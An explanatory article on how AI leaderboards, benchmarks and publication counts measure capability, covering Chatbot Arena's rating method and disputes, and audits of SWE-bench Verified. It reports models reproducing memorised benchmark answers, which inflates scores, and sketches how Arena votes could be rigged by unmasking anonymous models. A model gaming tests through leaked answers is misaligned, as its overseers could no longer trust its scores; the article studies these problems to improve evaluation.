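# Leaderboards and publication counts as measures of AI capability

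## What do leaderboards and publication counts record?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their test scores or by people's votes. Developers quote their positions when they release a model, and customers use the tables to choose one. Regulators have begun to rely on the underlying tests too. The European Union's AI Act uses these tests to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies. A publication count is the number of papers on a subject or by a group of authors in a given period. It is a less precise indicator, but people often treat its growth as a sign of how fast the whole field is advancing.

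Most models on today's best-known leaderboards are large language models, such as those in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A developer builds one by training a program with billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code environment.

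A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of the classic machine-learning benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Benchmarks for current language models mostly provide only evaluation data, and developers train on whatever text they choose.

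### From one question to a published score

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, uses a refined version called HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The model receives each question in a prompt and gives a single answer in its own words, without tools. A second language model grades the answer. Artificial Analysis says that on Humanity's Last Exam, the grader compares the answer with a reference answer, allows a small tolerance for numbers, and marks it right or wrong. The published score is the percentage of answers marked right, so each question on HLE-Diamond is worth a tenth of a percentage point.

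In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on HLE-Diamond with 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 64%. Both models got 78% of the reasoning questions right. The whole gap came from the knowledge questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. A reader who saw only the totals might well conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 reasons better.

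The score also depends on the test setup (which researchers also call the "harness"), meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget the tester uses. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much computation they spend before answering. On the company's overall index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. At low effort it would have ranked just below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer, which scored 36 at maximum effort. A leaderboard row therefore describes a model with a particular setup, even where the table lists only the model's name.

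### Four kinds of leaderboard

HLE-Diamond is a **fixed question set**, in which every model answers the same questions and is scored as a percentage against an answer key. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they become saturated over time, meaning that the best models score so alike, usually near the top, that the test no longer separates them. MNIST, a once-popular test of reading handwritten digits, became saturated long ago, and current methods get about 99.87% right. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index because it was saturated.

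**Votes between paired answers.** On a site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator turns many such votes into ratings, often with the Elo system used in chess or a similar method. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated d points above its opponent should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a single rating has no fixed meaning. Because there is no answer key, the ratings record which answers voters preferred, correct or not, on the questions they happened to ask.

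Some benchmarks give an agent a task and use software to check the result. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 scientific research tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with 63%. A task counts as passed only if all its tests pass, so an agent that completes nine tenths of a task gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing. Some benchmarks mix methods. FrontierCode 2.0, which consists of 132 programming tasks in real software projects, combines software tests with a language model's judgment of whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

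A **composite index** combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5 of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so one question on it moves the index by a hundredth of a point. The company acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric.

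The choice and weighting of tests are judgments that affect the rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, but it came first on only three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models shared first place on the other six. The switch from version 4.3 to version 5 also widened the gap between the overall leader and the best "open weights" model (one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, or in this case planned to publish) from 3 points to 12. A reader comparing the two tables could easily think the models had changed when the tests had.

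### How benchmarks came to steer machine learning

Early AI research had no agreed way to check whether promised progress had been made. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, disappointments of this kind left the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main funder, unsure what its money had achieved. In the 1980s the agency responded with the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same well-defined problem with shared data, and an evaluator scores the results on data the systems have not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with driving it. An abstract for a talk at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science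 (AAAS, 2011) says the practice began as a guard against fraud.

The speech tests of March 1987 already had most of the features of a modern benchmark. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) specified 100 recorded sentences for each type of system. For systems meant to understand any speaker, ten people read ten sentences each. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right, with none dropped or added. Pallett barred the laboratories from tuning their systems on the test recordings, but allowed many exceptions for experiments and warned that reuse on that scale amounts to training on the test.

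Accounts differ on how these tests affected the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the 1987 results showed that advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long "AI winter" of scarce funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, place the winter earlier and credit Wayne with restarting funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s and writes partly from memory, which is some reason to prefer this account for speech and language research.

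In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace the spread of this habit from TIMIT, a speech benchmark that grew out of DARPA's program, through a public repository of datasets set up by the graduate student David Aha, to ImageNet. ImageNet's annual competition began in 2010 and used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses per image and was marked wrong if none was correct. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network of a type that most computer-vision researchers had set aside, lowered it to 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that by 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlexNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate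 fell to 3.57% in 2015, already below a trained human's rate of roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organizers retired the classification contest.

### Reliability, validity and contamination

Psychologists worked out long ago which conclusions a test score can and cannot support, and a driving theory test illustrates the main distinctions. To pass in Britain, a learner must answer at least 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly and score at least 44 of 75 points on a separate hazard-spotting test, according to the government's *Theory test* page.

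Reliability is the consistency of a score. A learner who takes two versions of a test in the same week, without studying in between, should get about the same result on both. AI benchmarks often fall short of this because they have few tasks. If the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are a sample of all the research tasks that could have been included, a 63% score has a standard error of about 3 to 6 points, depending on how much repeated runs of the same task agree. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, four points lower. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some of the noise, but a four-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better.

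Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume shows up in test performance. Nobody can observe "understanding of the road" directly, so no single comparison settles whether the driving theory test measures it. The paper gives the example of a test on which students score higher the more their palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A researcher needs further evidence to distinguish the two, such as whether high scorers' palms also sweat at threats unrelated to school.

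Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on something other than the test. To measure it, an investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome independently, and calculates the correlation. For learner drivers, the obvious outcome is crashes. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, finds that testing knowledge of traffic rules appears to have no effect on crash risk, whereas testing hazard perception appears to reduce it somewhat. These findings concern the effect of introducing a test, which is different from the link between individual scores and later crashes. That link is hard to study because people who fail are not allowed to drive alone, so they have no crash record to compare. But SWOV also cites Australian research in which people who passed a hazard perception test went on to have fewer crashes than people who failed it. A test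 can thus be a fair measure of how well people know the rules but a poor predictor of whether they will crash.

Until January 2012, British learner drivers could study the actual theory test questions in published books. The government then stopped publishing them to prevent candidates from memorizing the answers, as its notice *Changes to the theory test* explains. The equivalent problem in AI is contamination, in which information about test answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability being tested. In the simplest case, the developer trained the model on text that included the questions and answers.

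### What a publication count contains

The number of AI papers depends on the database, the period and the rule for what qualifies as an AI paper. The rule might be a list of keywords, a subject category or a classifier program. Some databases include preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before or without peer review, so a careless count can include the same work twice, as a preprint and as a journal article. A paper that introduces a new method for training language models and a hospital study that applies a ten-year-old method to X-rays may both qualify, and each adds one to the total. The count leaves out research that companies don't publish, even if it is important.

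*From inference to prediction* (2026) counts papers on different statistical and machine-learning techniques in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and compares each technique's growth with that of scientific output as a whole. The comparison is needed because almost every subject grows when science does. Since 2015, the number of papers on AI and deep learning has grown faster than overall output in all four of the broad domains examined, while papers using the older methods of linear and logistic regression have stagnated or fallen behind. This is good evidence that researchers changed their tools, but it doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

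### Three inferences and Goodhart's law

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the logic of benchmarking as a formula in which a measurement and certain assumptions together imply a conclusion. The further the conclusion goes beyond the measurement, the more assumptions it needs. Readers of leaderboards and publication counts commonly draw three conclusions, and each needs its own support.

1. **From a score to the named ability.** A high score on a coding benchmark is supposed to mean that the model is good at coding. That requires, at least, that the answers did not leak to the model, that the tasks are numerous and representative enough, and that the scoring rule rewards what a competent programmer would call success.
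2. **From that ability to general capability.** Suppose that the model really is good at coding. It follows that the model is capable across the board only if coding ability goes together with other abilities, or if the benchmarks between them cover most of what "general" means.
3. **From a number of papers to progress in capability.** This requires that the papers report real advances, that the average paper contributes about as much as it used to, and that the advances concern what AI systems can do.

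In 2015 the winning system on ImageNet made fewer errors than a trained human at naming pictures from a list of 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. Some people called this "superhuman" performance, which was accurate for the score but had almost no support as a claim about vision in general.

All three inferences become harder once people start trying to raise the score. Eriksson and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score is informative because it usually rises with ability. Once money and reputation depend on the score, developers look for every way to raise it, including ways that don't improve ability, and the link between score and ability weakens. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the field knows much better how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive,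 than how to create benchmarks worth raising them on.

ImageNet shows that Goodhart's law doesn't always hold. Researchers tried for years to lower the error rate on ImageNet, and techniques they adopted because they lowered it, such as dropout and batch normalization, became standard in deep learning. Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", considers them broken but repairable. Publication counts have had no comparable success as a target. A university that promotes staff by the number of their papers gives them a reason to split one result into three, which triples the count without adding any findings.

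## How can the running of a leaderboard distort its ranking?

A leaderboard's operator decides which models are included, how often each one appears, which results are published and how those results are turned into a rating. Any of these decisions can change a model's rank without any change to the model. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The natural customers for that service are the developers whose models Arena ranks.

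### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings that changed after every vote. These depend on the order in which the votes arrive, so the operators switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that uses all the votes at once. It gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A program takes the list of votes, each with its two models and the winner, and searches for the strengths that make this list most probable. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. Ties need a rule, and *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for scientific questions that follows Chatbot Arena's method, duplicates all the votes and then counts half of the ties as wins for each side.

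The operators convert each strength π to a rating on a chess-like scale, R = 400 × log10(π) + a constant. This gives the Elo formula again, so a model that leads by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. That share is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 51% for a lead of 7.

The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. Each result implies a strength ratio of 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78. A must then be 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16 times as strong as C. That is a lead of 200 points, and it means A would be expected to win 76% of the votes against C.

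That inference needs a representative sample of votes, a constant mix of questions, and a chain of contests that links every model to every other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the operators ran the site in a way that undermined all three conditions. The paper combines data on about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the site showed them too rarely. They disclose this, but it is a reason to read their claims alongside the operators' reply.

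### Testing many variants and publishing one

In early April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place. Users were puzzled because it did not seem better to them than lower-ranked models. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public version, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators wrote that Meta should have made the customization clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the public version to the site.

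Singh and colleagues then estimated how much testing had taken place before the launch. They collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, plus 16 more to Meta on the site's separate image leaderboard. These attributions are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. A developer could see each variant's score, release the variant it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

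Testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose that a developer tests ten variants, each with a true rating of 1500, and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes give. Some variants will score above 1500 by luck and others below. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant should score about 1515. The expected gain is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27. Gains of this size can change a model's rank near the top of the table. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces the ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026. Three models were in places seven to nine with 1503 points each, and 15 more points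 would have put any of them third.

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much testing multiple variants raises a score. In their simulation, testing 20 variants added about 50 points, although a summary in their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. Arena objects in a published reply that the spread of scores in the simulation was an arbitrary choice, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

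Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about the variants. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, and luck alone would give the best of 50 equally good variants a gain of about 14 points, which is close to the operators' figure. For a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is too much spread to come from luck with so many votes, so voters would have to like some variants much better than others. They may well have done so with Meta's variants, but Singh and colleagues had no access to those variants' scores.

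The operators are right that fresh votes reduce the effect of luck. If a variant gains a 15-point bonus by luck in its first 1,200 votes, another 3,600 votes shrink the bonus to about 4 points. Fresh votes don't remove a real difference in appeal, and the operators see no reason they should, because in their view a good benchmark helps developers find their best model. But the chosen variant is the one that Arena's visitors like most, and it may not be the best at anything else.

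Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The operators answered that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. They are right, since with margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit this noise by testing many copies and publishing only the highest scorer. Two different versions of a larger Aya model, both of which did well on Cohere's internal tests, scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

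It is harder to tell whether every developer had the same opportunity. The operators write that anyone may test as many variants as the site can handle, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and infer that only some developers knew of the option. In their reply, the operators promise that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which gives this inference some support. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the operators' first responses did not address selective publication, and asked for a footnote showing how many variants were tested to get each top score.

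### Length, layout and position

A developer can seek votes by working on features that please voters, whether or not the content improves. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller voting experiment modeled on Arena, reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena tries to correct for this preference with a method called style control, which has been the default on its main leaderboard since May 2025.

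Style control adds terms to the regression for the differences in style between the two answers. In simplified form,

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B),

where the strengths are now on a logarithmic scale. The program estimates γ from the votes at the same time as the strengths. If long answers win more often than the strengths of their models would predict, γ for length comes out positive, and the program credits those extra wins to length. The ratings then predict votes between answers that are alike in style.

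Style control corrects only for the features that the operators measure, so flattery or a confident tone can still win votes. It may also take deserved credit away from answers that are longer because they are more complete.

The layout of the page can also affect votes. In May 2026 the operators began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. The operators added a term to the regression for each bias.

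Arena's newer leaderboard for agents relies on behavioral signals as well as votes. One signal measured how quickly a model recovered after a command failed, so a model whose commands never failed earned no credit for avoiding failures. In October 2026 the operators replaced this measure with the number of failures per command, and many models changed rank.

### Unequal shares of the questions

Each contest sends a visitor's question to two models, so developers learn more about what visitors ask when their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from these contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while one from the startup Reka appeared in at most 3.3%.

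Part of this dispute was about which models to count as open. The operators complained that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8% because it left out open-weight models, and they said the correct share was 40.9%. The revised paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the figure. The operators also say they show the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors get better answers that way.

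Appearing in more contests makes a model's rating more precise but does not in itself raise it, since the Bradley–Terry model allows for different numbers of contests. It also gives the developer more data for training. This data stays useful because visitors repeat questions. In a sample from December 2024, 7.3% of the questions were asked again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from the arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. Each copy answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a fixed test built from arena visitors' questions, and a language model judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with 30%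 and 49.9% with 70%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

The operators reply that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena because it has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its creators had reported a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) later reported weaker agreement between AI judges' rankings and Arena's human ranking, listing values of Kendall's tau between 0.43 and 0.54. A tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put three quarters of model pairs in the same order. The training experiment is therefore good evidence that training on arena data helps a model score better with an AI judge on similar questions, but the gain in human votes remains uncertain.

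### Removing models from the comparison

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. That difference is modest, and the effect of removal on the ratings of the remaining models is a larger problem.

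If a model leaves a leaderboard before visitors' questions change, it keeps a rating that it earned on the old mix, and its old contests continue to affect other models' ratings. Russian questions, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Results on the old mix may not predict results on the new one. Similarly, if Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, we can infer that Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but we can't infer who would win at tennis.

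Singh and colleagues simulated the removal of a model from a leaderboard, using four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task and only 20% of the time on the other. Contests were mostly on the first task at the start, then shifted toward the second. When they removed D halfway through, the final order of the four models changed, with B and C placed too high and A and D too low. In another simulation, they restricted which models could face each other, and the program ranked several of them wrongly. These results show how removals can distort a ranking, but they don't establish how many places on the real leaderboard were wrong.

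### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's rules as of April 30, 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adopt one of them in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no retraction | Arena shares the scores of unreleased variants privately with the developer, then removes the variants |
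| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; developers may test several, as far as the system's capacity allows |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; reasons for removal include a newer model in the same series and cheaper, strictly better rivals |
| Choose the pairings that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with more for new or leading ones; the regression reweights votes to compensate |
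| List all removed models publicly | Adopted |

Other changes address the Llama 4 episode more directly. A developer that wants a public score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Since September 2025, the site has also labeled a score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, until enough fresh votes arrive. The May 2025 rules specified 2,000 fresh votes, but only for models with more than ten variants in testing. The 2026 rules cover every model tested anonymously before release but give no number.

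The site has become less open. In May 2025 the operators promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July onward, so that outsiders could reproduce it. The 2026 rules mention only "a fraction of the data". Developers can still test many variants and publish one, and readers still can't see how many were tested.

### Close races and rigged votes

Small distortions matter because the leading models have such similar scores. In the November 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1527 points to 1520, with margins of error of 10 and 5 points. If the errors are independent, the 7-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true order could easily be the reverse. IT之家 reported that the top two were only 2 points apart in early September. In November, first and tenth place were 26 points apart, which means the leader should win only 54% of votes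 against the tenth model.

By a rough calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon would have lost its lead if about 40 of its 4,262 votes had been losses instead of wins, assuming that all other ratings stayed the same. In a nearly even contest, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14% of the votes, so a 7-point lead corresponds to about 1%.

Someone who wanted to rig the ranking would first have to recognize the favored model behind its anonymous label. This can be easy. Singh and colleagues identified private variants simply by asking them. The attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) explains that the site calculates all its ratings from one shared pool of votes. Votes against a close rival can therefore help even in contests without the favored model.

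The site's defenses include automated bot checks, a daily limit on votes from each internet address and, since September 2025, a filter that discards votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These make an attack more expensive, but they would be less effective against a patient group of real people who vote honestly most of the time. Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found such rankings could be manipulated cheaply, but did not look for actual cases.

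### What a preference ranking measures well

With enough honest votes, the ranking is a good measure of which answers Arena's visitors prefer for the questions they ask. Few fixed tests cover such open-ended requests. The steady supply of new questions also limits contamination but does not eliminate it, because some questions are repeated. Reiter (2025) respects Chatbot Arena more than most leaderboards and considers it a more meaningful guide to real-world usefulness than multiple-choice tests, but probably easier to game.

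According to The Decoder, Arena's operators think it is good if testing on the site helps developers meet the preferences of millions of people, which is a fair point in their defense. Those preferences are close to what a company needs to know when choosing a model to chat with its customers, if the customers resemble Arena's visitors. They are much less useful for judging whether a legal argument or a proof is correct, because visitors may not notice mistakes.

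Large gaps are far more trustworthy than small ones. On Arena's leaderboard for building web pages in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1824 points, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1819, and the third model scored 1772. The order of the first two is uncertain, but their lead over the rest is several times larger than the boost from picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants, if each had as many votes as these models. Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the general leaderboard, was fourth on this one, 55 points behind the leader.

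## Do benchmarks test the ability they are named after?

A score on a fixed test with an answer key supports a claim about "reasoning" or "software engineering" only if the test's designers chose the tasks and scoring rule well, even though the score does not depend on visitors' taste.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the designers of language-model benchmarks justify these choices. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

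For every paper, a reviewer recorded the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, the task, the metric, and the claims the designers made from the results. For GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. The claims are the designers' conclusions about reasoning based on that score.

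Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but about half of those definitions were contested. People disagree, for example, about which answers do harm, so the definition of "harmlessness" is contested. Many phenomena also combine several abilities. AgentBench measures "agentic capabilities", which include recognizing what the user wants and producing output in a set structure, so a low total score does not show which ability is missing.

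Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. FANToM, for instance, tests "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what other people believe) with questions about invented conversations. Other benchmarks use questions that were easy to get, such as problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

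A benchmark's scores can depend on abilities it was not meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may receive no credit. On GSM8K, a model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic error. The designers gave their own model a calculator for this reason but did not build one into the benchmark, so scores from different testers may not be comparable.

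Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on its coding benchmark with 43.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 second with 42.7%, but gave no margins of error. The gap is about seven of the 731 tasks. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, now gives each score a margin of error of 3.6 points either way, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

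Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, but this overstates how often such comparisons were made. The designers made one in only 23 cases, while in 119 others the reviewers had marked the benchmark itself as realistic. The reviewers found the designers' claims consistent with their own definitions in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, so open exaggeration was rare. The usual weakness was the link between the broad ability named and the particular questions used to test it.

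These percentages are less exact than they look. Two people independently reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the best known. And it mostly records what designers reported, so a benchmark with a careless paper may still be a good test. Checking this requires inspecting the tasks themselves, as OpenAI did in 2026 with two successive coding benchmarks.

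### How a GitHub issue becomes a scored task

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss software projects. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has a solution submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these issues and pull requests into a benchmark.

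The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench were selected from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. To qualify, a pull request had to have been merged by the maintainers, resolve an issue, and add or change some of the project's automatic tests. At least one test also had to fail without the fix and pass with it.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The reported issue is that Django accepts usernames that end with a line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in "$", which also matches just before a final line break. The human programmer replaced "$" with "\Z", which matches only at the very end of the text.

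A model attempting this task receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with older tests that check whether the rest of the project still works. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. The average project has about 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix adds or removes about 33, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the job.

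Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human programmer had edited. Later agents could search the project and run code themselves.

The tests used for scoring may reject a good fix because a programmer wrote them with a different fix in mind. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. It had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. For over a year, developers quoted scores on this set when they released a model.

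Even without flaws, SWE-bench Verified would cover only part of software engineering. All of its tasks are in Python, and by Deng and colleagues' count, 161 of the 500 require changing only one or two lines. Code can also pass the tests without being good enough for a maintainer to merge.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks were at fault. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

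In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the issue does not describe. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems with one function. The benchmark's task describes only the third, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that problem but still failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

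The audit found flaws in about 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the full set of 500. If passing those 82 required leaked knowledge and the other 418 tasks were sound, a model without leaked knowledge could score at most about 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% was only about 14 tasks below that.

Both assumptions could be wrong. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might solve some of them by luck. For example, it might choose the name "get_annotation" because it resembles other names in the project. That would raise the ceiling. OpenAI also did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Some of these may have the same flaws, and o3 may have solved them only because it had seen the answers. That would lower the ceiling.

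A model could also score close to the ceiling and still fail more than a tenth of the sound tasks, because some of the tasks it solved may be flawed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Suppose that all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, and that a model solved those 31, no other flawed tasks, and 400 tasks in total, for a score of 80%. It would have solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, leaving 49 unsolved.

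One of the 31, another Django task, shows where the extra successes can come from. Its tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Such knowledge would be useful to a working programmer, but here it supplied part of the answer that was missing from the issue.

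OpenAI looked for more such cases by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced the human fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix for the Django username task when given only the task's ID.

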